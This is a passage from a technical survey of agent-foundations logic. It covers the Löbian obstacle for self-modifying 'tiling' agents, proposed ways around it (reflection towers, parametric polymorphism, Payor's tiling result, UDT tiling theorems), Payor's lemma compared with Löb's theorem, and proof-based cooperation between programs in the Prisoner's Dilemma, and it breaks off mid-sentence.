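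Ahrenbach proposes two systems with separate operators for knowledge and belief. Both keep K and Nec for each operator, the truth axiom for knowledge, and the consistency axiom for belief, and both assume that agents believe whatever they know. They drop positive and negative introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it, or believe something without believing that it believes it. In their place, the first system has an axiom called Reasonable Belief, under which an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second has a weaker axiom, Supported Belief, under which an agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ.

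Removing axiom 4 blocks the standard proof of Löb's theorem, but it does not make the systems safe for self-referential agents. Both systems keep the truth axiom and Nec for knowledge, so Montague's proof shows that they are inconsistent if they contain a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence". Ahrenbach's definition of a Löb-safe logic does not rule out this inconsistency because it requires only that one of the conditions for Löb's theorem fail. The proof that the first system is safe covers only the belief operator.

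Even for belief, Ahrenbach's countermodel to Löb's theorem leaves out the self-referential sentences that motivated the paper. It contains a world that has access only to itself, and at such a world no sentence can be equivalent to "the agent does not believe this sentence". The conclusion about belief is still correct for the belief operator alone. Some Rosser predicates satisfy K, Nec and the consistency axiom, and arithmetic supplies all the fixed points. An agent can therefore have consistent beliefs of this kind if it gives up axiom 4. Ahrenbach's systems would have to restrict Nec to keep the truth axiom for knowledge as well, with classical logic and unrestricted self-reference. An agent's knowledge would then always be true, but the agent would not always know this.

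## Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

An agent that builds a successor cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it cannot check the successor's proofs one at a time. It needs a general reason to believe that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the difficulty of finding such a reason the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They studied tiling agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that one design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor.

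### The obstacle, premise by premise

Let T be the theory in which the agent reasons. Let S(b) mean that action b is safe, and let D(b) mean that the successor will take b.

| Premise | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before action | The agent does something, such as building a successor, only if T proves that it is safe. | Design |
| Equal standard | The successor takes an action only if T proves that it is safe. | Design |
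| Known design | T proves that the successor follows this rule. | Design |
| Unforeseen actions | The agent cannot work out in advance what the successor will do. | Design |
| Löb's conditions | T has the fixed-point lemma, and □ satisfies Nec, K and 4. | Logic |

These premises lead to the obstacle in four steps.

1. T ⊢ D(b) → □S(b) for every b, because the agent knows the successor's design.
2. To approve the successor, the agent needs T ⊢ D(b) → S(b) for every b.
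3. Since the agent cannot foresee the successor's actions, the only general way from step 1 to step 2 seems to be □S(b) → S(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only if it already proves S(b).

Only step 3 is not a strict deduction. It becomes one if the successor takes every action it can prove safe, because D(b) is then equivalent to □S(b).

The obstacle arises even when T proves that an action is unsafe, because T would have to prove its own consistency to rule out a proof that the action is safe. If the successor acts on Rosser provability instead, T can prove that the successor will not take such an action, but the agent still has no general assurance about actions that T has proved neither safe nor unsafe.

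An agent that could simulate its successor would avoid the obstacle by checking each proof as it appeared, but it would then gain little from the successor's reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) therefore keep Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that a tiling result allow for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict, and call it the Vingean Principle.

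### Changing the successor's theory

The simplest way around the problem is to let the successor reason in a weaker theory than the agent does. The agent reasons in a theory with reflection for T, and its successor reasons in T. As with any reflection tower, each generation is weaker than the last, and the sequence must end after finitely many generations because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

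The loss affects the successor's abilities as well as its trust. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and every strategy eventually wins. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. A parent that reasons in PA with uniform reflection for PA can combine the separate proofs into a proof for all heights, but a successor that reasons only in PA can't.

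An endless sequence of theories avoids this decline, but it must be constructed carefully to be consistent. Suppose each theory Tₙ has reflection for Tₙ₊₁, written □ₙ₊₁φ → φ. T₀ can prove that raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof, so it proves □₀φ → □₁φ for any φ that does not mention the indices. With reflection for T₁, it then proves □₀φ → φ. This is reflection for itself, so T₀ is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

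Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the sequence by adding a condition to the axiom:

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

Here ψ(n) means that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. Each Tₙ can verify ψ(n) by calculation and so has reflection for the next theory. Raising the indices in a proof now requires ψ(n) for every n, which T₀ cannot prove. The drawback is that T₀ proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, because otherwise it would again have reflection for itself. An agent that reasons in T₀ therefore believes that ZF is inconsistent, which is false if ZF is consistent.

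Benja Fallenstein showed that an endless sequence of this general kind can be sound if each theory proves only that the next is consistent. To see how, let PA₀ be PA, and let each PAₙ₊₁ add to PAₙ the statement that PAₙ is consistent. Let Tₙ be PA with one further axiom: if x is the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then PAₓ₋ₙ is consistent. If ZF is consistent, there is no such x and the axiom is true. Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ by considering two cases:

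- If ZF is consistent, so is Tₙ₊₁, because ZF proves all its axioms.
- If ZF is inconsistent, x exists, and Tₙ can verify that it is greater than n. The extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ then amounts to the consistency of PAₓ₋ₙ₋₁, which is already an axiom of PAₓ₋ₙ. Tₙ has the axiom that PAₓ₋ₙ is consistent, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.

Consistency is enough for safety claims that a calculation can check at each step, but more complex claims would need reflection.

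Fallenstein's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory but weakens what the parent may conclude. The theory has a new constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and the axioms

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ⁻),

where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. These axioms hold whatever number κ is. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. If they hold when κ is n, everything the theory proves is true for κ = n. So if the theory proves φ, then φ⁻ is true for κ = n + 1, which is what the axiom for n + 1 requires.

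If κ is positive and a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Since κ can be arbitrarily large, a designer can regard the guarantee as lasting as long as necessary, but the agent cannot draw this conclusion because it cannot prove even κ > 0, which would imply ¬□⊥. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that used this theory to form beliefs about the world.

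### Assertibility in place of provability

Nik Weaver gives up classical logic and changes what the agent has to establish. Weaver adds an assertibility predicate A to PA and does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not assertible. A system of this kind that is sound for arithmetic can in effect verify its own soundness.

The sentence δ, equivalent to ¬A(δ), shows how the system avoids Montague's contradiction. The system proves that δ is false and that if δ is assertible, so is a contradiction. In classical logic, the falsity of δ would imply A(δ), so the system would prove A(⊥). In intuitionistic logic, it implies only ¬¬A(δ), so A(⊥) does not follow.

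However, the system cannot prove ¬A(⊥) either. If it did, it could infer ¬A(δ), and hence δ, which it has refuted. It therefore cannot prove A(φ) → φ for every φ, since the instance for ⊥ is equivalent to ¬A(⊥). An agent that uses Weaver's system must accept "it is assertible that this action is safe" as sufficient grounds for acting, even though it cannot infer from this that the action is safe.

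### Soundness as a belief outside the logic

Another response is to accept Löb's theorem but deny that it creates an obstacle. An agent that acts on proofs in a logic L already assumes that L's theorems are true of its environment. This belief is about how L's symbols relate to the world, and it is not part of L. If the agent expects its own proofs in L to have true conclusions, it should expect the same of another agent's proofs in L, such as a subordinate's, and it does not need a proof that L is sound in either case.

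Abram Demski replied that this proposal does not specify a new agent. If the outside belief has no effect on the agent's decisions, the agent behaves exactly like the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed, so it cannot approve its successor. If the belief does affect them, one can describe the agent as reasoning in a stronger logic L′, which is L plus the statement that L is sound. Like any stage of a reflection tower, L′ lacks reflection for itself, so the agent can trust successors that use L but not an exact copy of itself.

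The proposal's defender answered that a subordinate's further beliefs do not matter if it produces only valid proofs in L. This is correct when the agent delegates theorem proving, where even a subordinate with inconsistent beliefs could be useful. But a successor that must approve its own successors needs more than L, because it has to act on the belief that L is sound. Its parent must then trust L′. For a whole line of successors, the proposal is therefore a single step of descending trust.

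Demski did accept a more radical version, in which logic does not govern the agent's decisions at the most basic level. A learning system, for example, might treat logic as a tool and decide when to rely on it. This version gives up the premise that the agent needs a proof before it acts, and leaves open how the learning system can justify trusting a successor that learns in the same way.

### Payor's proof that proofs will exist

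Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, keeps classical logic and a single theory T for all generations, but changes the property that the agent has to prove. Each program is asked whether it wants some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. Accepting the chocolate stands for safe behaviour, and every program in a chain of successors should accept it.

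The natural definition of a good program X is

good(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate ∧ ∀Y (X accepts Y → good(Y)).

To avoid circularity, Payor defines good(X) by the condition that every finite chain of successors that starts with X consists of programs that take the chocolate. Let Bot be the program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves good(Y). Then

T ⊢ good(Bot) ↔ ∀Y (□good(Y) → good(Y)).

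Bot accepts itself only if T proves the right-hand side. Let Y be a program that T can prove refuses the chocolate, so that good(Y) is equivalent to ⊥. If T proved the right-hand side, it would also prove □⊥ → ⊥, which a consistent T cannot do, by Löb's theorem.

The new definition has an additional box:

good′(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate ∧ ∀Y (X accepts Y → □good′(Y)).

A program is good′ if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good′. This definition refers to good′ only inside the provability operator □, so the fixed-point lemma for formulas with a variable directly gives such a predicate. Let Bot′ be the program that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when □good′(Y).

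1. T ⊢ Bot′ takes the chocolate, by design.
2. T ⊢ ∀Y (Bot′ accepts Y → □good′(Y)), also by design.
3. T ⊢ good′(Bot′), by steps 1 and 2 and the definition of good′.
4. T ⊢ □good′(Bot′), by Nec. So Bot′ accepts itself.

The argument uses only fixed points and Nec, so Bot′ would accept itself even if K, 4, RM and contraction all failed.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had considered a similar idea, which fails because it uses "or" where Payor uses "and". It lets the agent take any action b with the property P(b) ↔ S(b) ∨ □P(b), meaning that b is safe or provably has this same property. For every action b, T then proves □P(b) → P(b), so by Löb's theorem it also proves P(b), even if b is unsafe. Under Payor's definition, T can prove good′(Y) only if it also proves that Y takes the chocolate.

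The fixed-point lemma can supply many predicates that satisfy the definition of good′, but Löb's theorem makes them all equivalent, so an agent need not limit its trust to successors that use the same one. A commenter on Payor's post objected that it would have to, then withdrew the objection for this reason. Let g and h be two versions of good′, and let U be the statement that they hold of the same programs. If U is provable, then □g(Y) and □h(Y) are equivalent for every Y, and so are g(X) and h(X) for every X. Thus T ⊢ □U → U, and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ U. This argument needs K and 4. An agent whose □ satisfies only Nec can trust an exact copy of itself but may be unable to trust a successor that uses a different version of good′.

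Payor also argues that Bot′ accepts every successor that the original Bot would accept. To prove this, let V be the statement that □good(Y) → □good′(Y) for every Y, and suppose V is provable. If T proves good(X), it can prove that X takes the chocolate and that any successor Y of X is provably good. By V, each such Y is provably good in the new sense, so T proves good′(X). Hence □V → V, and Löb's theorem gives V. Since Bot accepts only provably good successors, V also implies good′(Bot), so Bot′ accepts Bot.

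This argument works only if T can prove that X accepts Y whenever X does, a condition Payor's sketch does not state. A program that halts and answers "yes" meets this condition, because T can check the computation. But Payor's setup represents programs by sentences, which need not meet it. For example, suppose Z accepts no successors, and it takes the chocolate if and only if T is consistent. Suppose also that X always takes the chocolate, accepts Z if and only if T is consistent, and accepts no other successor. T proves good(X), because whenever X accepts Z, Z takes the chocolate. But good′(X) is equivalent to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which T cannot prove if it is sound. The claim that Bot′ accepts everything Bot accepts is therefore correct for programs whose acceptance of successors T can verify, but not for arbitrary sentences.

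Even some sensible programs fail the test. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y when □□good′(Y). For a Y that refuses the chocolate, T would have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥, which a sound T cannot do.

Bot′ can prove good′(Bot′), but it cannot infer that its successors will take the chocolate. It can prove only that its first successor provably takes the chocolate, that the next one provably provably does so, and so on. Payor removes these provability operators by assuming, from outside T, that T is sound.

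For programs whose answers T can verify, a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose Bot′ accepts X₁, and X₁ accepts X₂. Then T proves good′(X₁), and so proves □good′(X₂). If T also satisfies the converse of Nec, it proves good′(X₂). Repeating this step shows that, for each program in the chain, T proves that it takes the chocolate. T could verify any refusal, so if T is consistent, none of the programs refuses.

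Bot′ can accept an unsafe successor even when T is consistent. For example, let T be PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and let X₁ be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts every successor. T proves that everything is provable, so it proves □good′(Y) for every Y, and therefore good′(X₁). Bot′ then accepts X₁, which may accept a program that refuses the chocolate. The original Bot would not accept X₁. Since good(X₁) is false, some finite chain is a counterexample, and T can refute good(X₁) by checking that chain. Bot is therefore safe whenever T is consistent. Bot′ can accept itself, but its safety requires a stronger assumption about T.

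Payor calls the method brittle because it works only where one can place an additional box directly before another proof search. A LessWrong user named Giles had suggested the idea 13 years earlier. Payor explains that it works because a proof of fixed length cannot establish that proofs of every length can be trusted, but it can show that a suitable proof will exist whenever a new successor appears.

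### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski has since lost interest in the logical approach to tiling, but not in using Löb-like reasoning for cooperation. Demski thinks that proving the system as a whole has certain properties and will keep them under reasonable assumptions is a better goal than proving a safety property for every action. Researchers should then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

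Demski and colleagues accordingly define trust in terms of preference instead of proof. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if an agent trusts its future self even when it could make changes that would remove those properties. The same definition of trust covers a human's trust in an AI system and an AI system's willingness to leave human decisions alone.

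Their theorems concern updateless decision theory, or UDT, which responds to an observation in whatever way it would have been best to commit to beforehand. UDT 1.1 chooses its responses to all possible observations at once, as a single policy. If a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that self-modifies, because another policy has the same outward behaviour without self-modifying. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice and so never has to trust a later one.

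An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, knowing whether it is making the first or second choice but not remembering what it chose before. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude these cases.

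The paper's main theorem allows only self-modifications that fix the response to one other observation and do not cause further modifications. Let m be a self-modifying action that forces the agent to take action c in a later situation. The proof shows that m is no better than the best ordinary action:

1. The value of m equals the value of an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, given that the agent will take c anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
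2. That value is at most the value of the best pair consisting of an ordinary action now and any action later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it knows only that its later action will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which action that is. The paper calls this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The agent is certain that the later action from the best pair is also the one that UDT 1.0 would choose on its own. This assumption rules out coordination failures.
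5. The agent already knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so the condition in step 4 adds no information. The value of m is therefore at most that of the best ordinary action.

The agent does not need to predict its later action, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean Principle. It also avoids Löb's theorem, because the argument compares expected values and never infers a statement from its provability. But Faith in Joint Argmax largely takes the place of reflection in the logical version. It requires the agent's estimate of the value of its later choice to be at least as high as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. They also note that the proof nests one expectation inside another, and so depends on a probability distribution that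 can describe itself.

The conclusion also differs in kind from the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. The argument shows that the agent does not strictly prefer to change itself, but not that its actions are safe. An agent with harmful goals could meet all the assumptions and would then have no incentive to abandon those goals.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the unrealistic knowledge that the theorem requires. It starts from the fact that errors do not grow through the proof. If the estimate in step 3 is too low by at most ε, then self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The paper then gives conditions under which the average error of an agent that learns from repeated decisions tends to zero, and with it the average apparent advantage of self-modification.

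Learning alone does not remove the need for step 4. One action can be better than another whatever the agent does later, yet have a lower expected value, if the agent's present choice is correlated with its later action. In the paper's example, one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does later, and another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. If the agent always follows the first action with the bad later action and the second with the good one, their expected values are 0.2 and 0.8. One way to exclude such cases is to assume that the later action is independent of the present choice. The paper also gives a condition that the agent can check for itself, but using it may lead to a policy that is not the best overall. A third option is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but at a rate that falls to zero. This requires repeated decisions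 with stable rewards.

A guarantee about averages is weaker than the original theorem, because the agent may still strictly prefer self-modification infinitely often, as long as these occasions become rare enough. This matters if a single change is irreversible. Demski (2025), in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, pursues a different improvement, suggested by Scott Garrabrant, in which separate instances of a UDT agent communicate. *Tiling Without Omniscience* suggests that communication might also help with successors that learn their own probabilities. Its theorems do not cover such successors, because predecessor and successor share a single set of probabilities throughout.

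## Payor's lemma and the two rules it uses

Payor's tiling result avoids Löb's theorem by putting an additional box into the definition of a good program. Payor's lemma makes a similar change to the premise of Löb's theorem. For any sentence x,

if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

Löb's theorem starts from □x → x, while Payor's lemma starts from the premise that x is true if T can prove □x → x. According to *Payor's Lemma*, a LessWrong page that indexes posts on the subject, Andrew Critch introduced the lemma in February 2023. The page describes it as a possible alternative to Löb's theorem in agent foundations, because it is simpler and may still work when probabilistic belief replaces proof.

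For example, suppose a device controls a lamp, and let x be the sentence "the lamp lights up". The device searches for a proof in T of □x → x and lights the lamp if it finds one. If T proves that the device works this way, then T proves □(□x → x) → x. By the lemma, T then proves that the lamp lights up.

### The proof

The proof takes six lines. Critch explains it in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) by letting x mean that a group cooperates. The group is "trustworthy" if □x → x holds, i.e. if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will.

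| Line | T proves | Reason | Critch's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | RM | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Hypothesis | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | It is trustworthy. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Nec | It is verifiably trustworthy. |
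| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 | It cooperates. |

Critch justified line 2 by Nec and K, but RM is enough because T has already proved the implication involved. Demski made this point in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), which calls RM "weak distributivity". The lemma therefore holds in MN, the logic whose only rules for the box are RM and Nec. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic and does not need axiom 4. The post also says that a logic with only the weaker rule is probably not normal. In fact it is not, because K does not follow from RM and Nec.

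Some natural operators satisfy RM and Nec but not K. Suppose □φ means that at least one member of a group can prove φ. If one member can prove φ → ψ and another can prove φ, it may be that no member can prove ψ, so K can fail. But every member can prove the theorems of T and the consequences of any single sentence they can prove, so RM and Nec hold and Payor's lemma still applies.

The proof also needs no contraction. It uses the hypothesis twice, but the hypothesis is a theorem of T, not an assumption inside an implication, so it can be used any number of times.

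### Where the self-reference comes from

Unlike the standard proof of Löb's theorem, this proof does not introduce an auxiliary sentence ψ, so it needs no fixed-point lemma. But Payor's lemma is of little use without a suitable x. If x is an ordinary statement about the weather, there is usually no reason to expect T to prove □(□x → x) → x. In the lamp example, T can prove it because the device's program refers to the device's own behaviour. The fixed-point lemma guarantees that such sentences exist by supplying an x with T ⊢ x ↔ □(□x → x). Payor's lemma originally assumed this equivalence, until Critch noticed that one direction is enough.

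Payor's lemma holds without self-reference in the single-world model that refutes Löb's theorem, where □φ has the same truth value as φ. It holds there only because its premise becomes (x → x) → x, which is equivalent to its conclusion, x.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which Critch co-wrote, conjectured that Löb's theorem itself can be proved without the auxiliary fixed point. The idea was to construct an entire proof that refers to itself. Payor's lemma does not settle this conjecture, because it avoids the fixed point by strengthening the premise.

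### What happens without Nec or RM

Payor's lemma needs **Nec**. Let □φ be the false sentence 0 = 1 for every φ. Then □(□x → x) → x is provable for every x, including ⊥, so the lemma fails if T is consistent. RM, K and 4 all hold, so none of them can replace Nec. The proof fails at line 5, where T would have to prove 0 = 1.

**RM.** Take a neighbourhood model with worlds 1, 2 and 3, and let x be true only at world 1. At world 2, the agent believes the set {1} and the set of all worlds. At worlds 1 and 3, it believes only the set of all worlds. Nec holds because, at every world, the agent believes whatever is true at all worlds.

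The sentence □x is true only at world 2, where x is false. So □x → x is true at worlds 1 and 3. No world has {1, 3} among its believed sets, so □(□x → x) is false everywhere. The lines of the proof come out as follows:

| Line | Formula | Worlds where it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | All |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | All |
| 4 | □x → x | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | None |
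| 6 | x | 1 |

The hypothesis in line 3 is true at every world, but the conclusion is not. The proof fails at line 2 because the agent at world 2 believes x but not its consequence □x → x. The model satisfies C (aggregation) and E (provably equivalent sentences have provably equivalent boxes), so these laws cannot replace RM either.

An actual provability predicate can fail in the same way. Let □ be ordinary provability in a consistent T, and use the fixed-point lemma to define a predicate □′ that agrees with □ except that it rejects the single sentence □′⊥ → ⊥. T can prove that □′ rejects this sentence, so

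T ⊢ □′(□′⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥.

This is Payor's premise for ⊥, but T does not prove ⊥. Nec still holds because the rejected sentence is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which, by Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove. The new predicate also satisfies C and 4, so C and 4 together cannot replace RM.

Line 2 needs only □x → □(y → x), a weaker principle than RM. By this principle, if x is provable, so is every implication whose conclusion is x. Mostowski's predicate, which accepts every proof except a proof of ⊥, satisfies this principle although it violates RM. One more step turns a proof of x into a proof of y → x, and the predicate accepts the new proof because its conclusion is not ⊥. Payor's lemma therefore holds for Mostowski's predicate, although Löb's theorem fails for it. If E holds, the weaker principle is equivalent to RM.

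### Comparison with Löb's theorem

Lines 1 to 4 of the proof derive Löb's premise, □x → x, from Payor's premise. If □ satisfies Löb's conditions, x then follows by Löb's theorem. The proof of Payor's lemma doesn't need all of those conditions, because line 6 uses Payor's stronger premise again. Payor's lemma therefore requires a stronger premise about x than Löb's theorem does, but fewer conditions on □.

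| | Löb's theorem | Payor's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | □x → x | □(□x → x) → x |
| Laws that the proof uses | Nec, K, 4 | Nec, RM |
| Auxiliary fixed point | Yes | No |
| Contraction | Yes | No |
| Result for x = ⊥, if T is consistent | T does not prove ¬□⊥ | T does not prove ¬□¬□⊥ |

In GL, the premises of Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem are equivalent. Line 2 gives □x → □(□x → x), and the axiom of GL gives the converse, so □x and □(□x → x) can replace each other in front of "→ x". For ordinary provability in PA, Payor's lemma therefore has no consequences that Löb's theorem lacks. *Is there only one FairBot* (2026) finds a similar equivalence for programs, where the condition for cooperating that Payor proposed is equivalent in GL to the one that defines FairBot.

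Payor's lemma holds for some predicates □ that satisfy laws too weak for Löb's theorem. One is Kurahashi's Rosser predicate that satisfies RM and 4 but not K. Another, which Kogure and Kurahashi constructed, obeys exactly the laws of MN with 4 and ¬□⊥ added. Payor's lemma holds for both because they satisfy Nec and RM. For each predicate, T proves □⊥ → ⊥, so it also proves □(□⊥ → ⊥) by Nec. T therefore cannot prove Payor's premise for ⊥, because it would then also prove ⊥.

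The difference affects which self-referential designs work. Suppose the device lights the lamp if and only if it finds a proof that the lamp lights up, so that T ⊢ x ↔ □x. With ordinary provability, Löb's theorem implies that the lamp lights up. With one of these Rosser predicates, the equivalence doesn't guarantee this, because ⊥ satisfies it too (T ⊢ ⊥ ↔ □⊥). If the device instead searches for a proof of □x → x, every sentence x for which T ⊢ x ↔ □(□x → x) is a theorem of T.

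The lemma also limits self-trust. An agent whose beliefs obey only RM and Nec may be able to assert □x → x for some x that it cannot prove. But it can assert □(□x → x) → x only if it can prove x. This second formula means that x is true if the agent believes that its belief in x would be correct. When x is ⊥, a consistent agent of this kind may be able to prove that it believes no contradiction, but it can never prove that it does not believe itself consistent.

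### Proving the lemma inside the theory

Like Löb's theorem, Payor's lemma has an internal form:

□(□(□x → x) → x) → □x.

This form needs K and 4, but still no fixed point. Write A for Payor's premise, □(□x → x) → x.

1. T ⊢ A → (□x → x), by line 2 of the six-line proof.
2. T ⊢ □A → □(□x → x), by RM.
3. T ⊢ □A → □□(□x → x), by step 2 and 4.
4. T ⊢ □A → (□□(□x → x) → □x), by K.
5. T ⊢ □A → □x, by steps 3 and 4.

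The logic K4 therefore proves the internal form of Payor's lemma, although it does not prove that of Löb's theorem.

Without axiom 4, the internal form can fail. The chain of worlds a, b and c that refuted the internal form of Löb's theorem is also a counterexample here. Let x be false at b and c. Then □x → x is false at c, so □(□x → x) is false at b and A is true at b. So □A is true at a, but □x is false at a.

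It can also fail when 4 and RM hold but K does not. One counterexample has three worlds, with x true only at world 1. The believed sets at world 1 are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and the set of all worlds. At world 2 they are all the non-empty sets except {3}, and at world 3 the only believed set is the set of all worlds. Then □x is true only at 2, and □x → x is true at 1 and 3. Since {1, 3} is a believed set at worlds 1 and 2, A is false only at 2. The agent at world 1 therefore believes A but not x. Payor's lemma applies to an agent with such beliefs, but the agent may be unable to prove that it does.

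### Belief, reliability and trust

In November 2025 Abram Demski compared the two results by calling □x belief, □x → x reliability, and □(□x → x) trust. In these terms, trust implies belief by the internal form of Löb's theorem. Line 2 of Payor's proof gives the converse, so under Löb's conditions an agent trusts its judgement of x exactly when it already believes x, which is the usual negative reading of Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma instead states that if trust provably implies x, then x is provable.

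Demski argues that trust and belief should not coincide for an uncertain agent, because someone can think their probability estimate for x is accurate even when it is low. The Rosser predicates above separate the two even without probabilities, since T proves both □(□⊥ → ⊥) and ¬□⊥. The equivalence of trust and belief therefore follows from Löb's conditions, and Payor's lemma does not require it.

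Both results can help an agent bring about an outcome it wants. Using Löb's theorem, the agent would arrange for belief in a good outcome to lead to that outcome, while using Payor's lemma, it would arrange for trust to lead to it. Demski tried to turn the trust-based approach into a general decision procedure but had not found a satisfactory version for probabilistic beliefs.

A commenter objected to the word "reliability" because □x → x can hold when an agent responds to believing x by making it true. The commenter preferred "hope", and pointed out that this disposition is harmful fatalism when x is a bad outcome. The objection is mathematically sound. Neither result depends on whether x is good or bad, so the agent's designer must choose x well.

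### Proofs with possible worlds

Critch estimates that proving group cooperation takes about six lines with Payor's lemma and about 18 if one first proves Löb's theorem. These counts depend on which results a proof may cite without proving them. For example, *Löb’s Lemma* proves Löb's theorem in six lines, but the proof uses an auxiliary fixed point and a lemma that needs its own proof.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) compares the proofs by how many steps they take from one possible world to another. For a single sentence x, suppose Payor's premise is true at every world of a Kripke model. Then from any world where x is false, there is an accessible world where □x is true and x is false.

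1. Suppose x is false at u. Then u has access to some v where □x is true and x is false.
2. Since x is false at v, the premise gives a world w, accessible from v, where x is false.
3. Since □x is true at v, x is true at w, which is a contradiction.

This argument works for any accessibility relation. Löb's premise implies only that wherever x is false, x is also false at some accessible world. Applying the premise repeatedly produces an endless chain of worlds but no contradiction. One can exclude endless chains, as the models of GL do, or add the auxiliary sentence ψ.

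The post's author found that proving cooperation between two programs takes two steps with Payor's approach and four with Löb's, and prefers the shorter route because it resembles ordinary reasoning about another player: "I imagine you imagining me, and we’re done." For a single sentence, though, the depths need not differ. Let ψ be equivalent to □ψ → x, let accessibility be transitive, and suppose x is false at u:

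1. Either ψ is false at u, or □ψ is false there and u has access to a world where ψ is false. At the world where ψ is false, call it v, □ψ is true and x is false.
2. By Löb's premise, v has access to some w where x is false.
3. Since □ψ is true at v, ψ is true at w, and by transitivity so is □ψ. Hence x is true at w, which is a contradiction.

What the Löbian proof needs in addition is the sentence ψ and transitivity, the counterpart of axiom 4.

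Kripke models always satisfy K, so these arguments do not cover MN. But Kogure and Kurahashi describe similar models for MN in which each world has access to non-empty sets of worlds. In these models, □φ is true at a world if every set accessible from it contains a world where φ is true. Payor's argument still takes two steps. If x is false at u, then u has access to a set in which □x is true and x is false at every world. By the same reasoning, any world v in that set has access to a set in which x is false at every world, which contradicts □x being true at v.

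## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma each concern a single sentence. When two programs read each other's code, there are two sentences to consider, one about each program's choice, and each choice can depend on what is provable about the other. The usual test case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so classical game theory predicts mutual defection.

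That prediction can fail if the players are programs that see each other's source code before choosing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two exact copies cooperate, but any difference in the code, however trivial, makes them defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that search for proofs about each other.

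In the table, A is the sentence "program A cooperates with program B", and B is the sentence "program B cooperates with program A". Each row gives the condition under which program A cooperates.

| Program A | Cooperates exactly when |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| FairBot | □B |
| Payor agent | □(□A → B) |
| PrudentBot | □B, and PA+1 proves that program B defects against DefectBot |

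PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥. The fixed-point lemma lets each program refer to its own code. The searches here cover proofs of every length, but a real program would have to stop at some limit.

### Three pairs that cooperate

Suppose that A is a Payor agent and B is a FairBot.

1. T ⊢ □A → B, by FairBot's design.
2. T ⊢ □(□A → B), by Nec. So T ⊢ A, by the Payor agent's design.
3. T ⊢ □A, by Nec. So T ⊢ B, by step 1.

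This proof uses Nec twice and no other law of □. FairBot's design already guarantees what the Payor agent needs to prove.

If both are Payor agents, the proof also needs RM:

1. T ⊢ B → (□A → B), a tautology.
2. T ⊢ □B → □(□A → B), by RM. So T ⊢ □B → A, by A's design.
3. T ⊢ □(□B → A), by Nec. So T ⊢ B, by B's design.
4. T ⊢ □B, by Nec. So T ⊢ A, by step 2.

Two FairBots are harder. Their designs give only □B → A and □A → B, and neither program can start by proving that the other cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev showed that Löb's theorem settles the matter:

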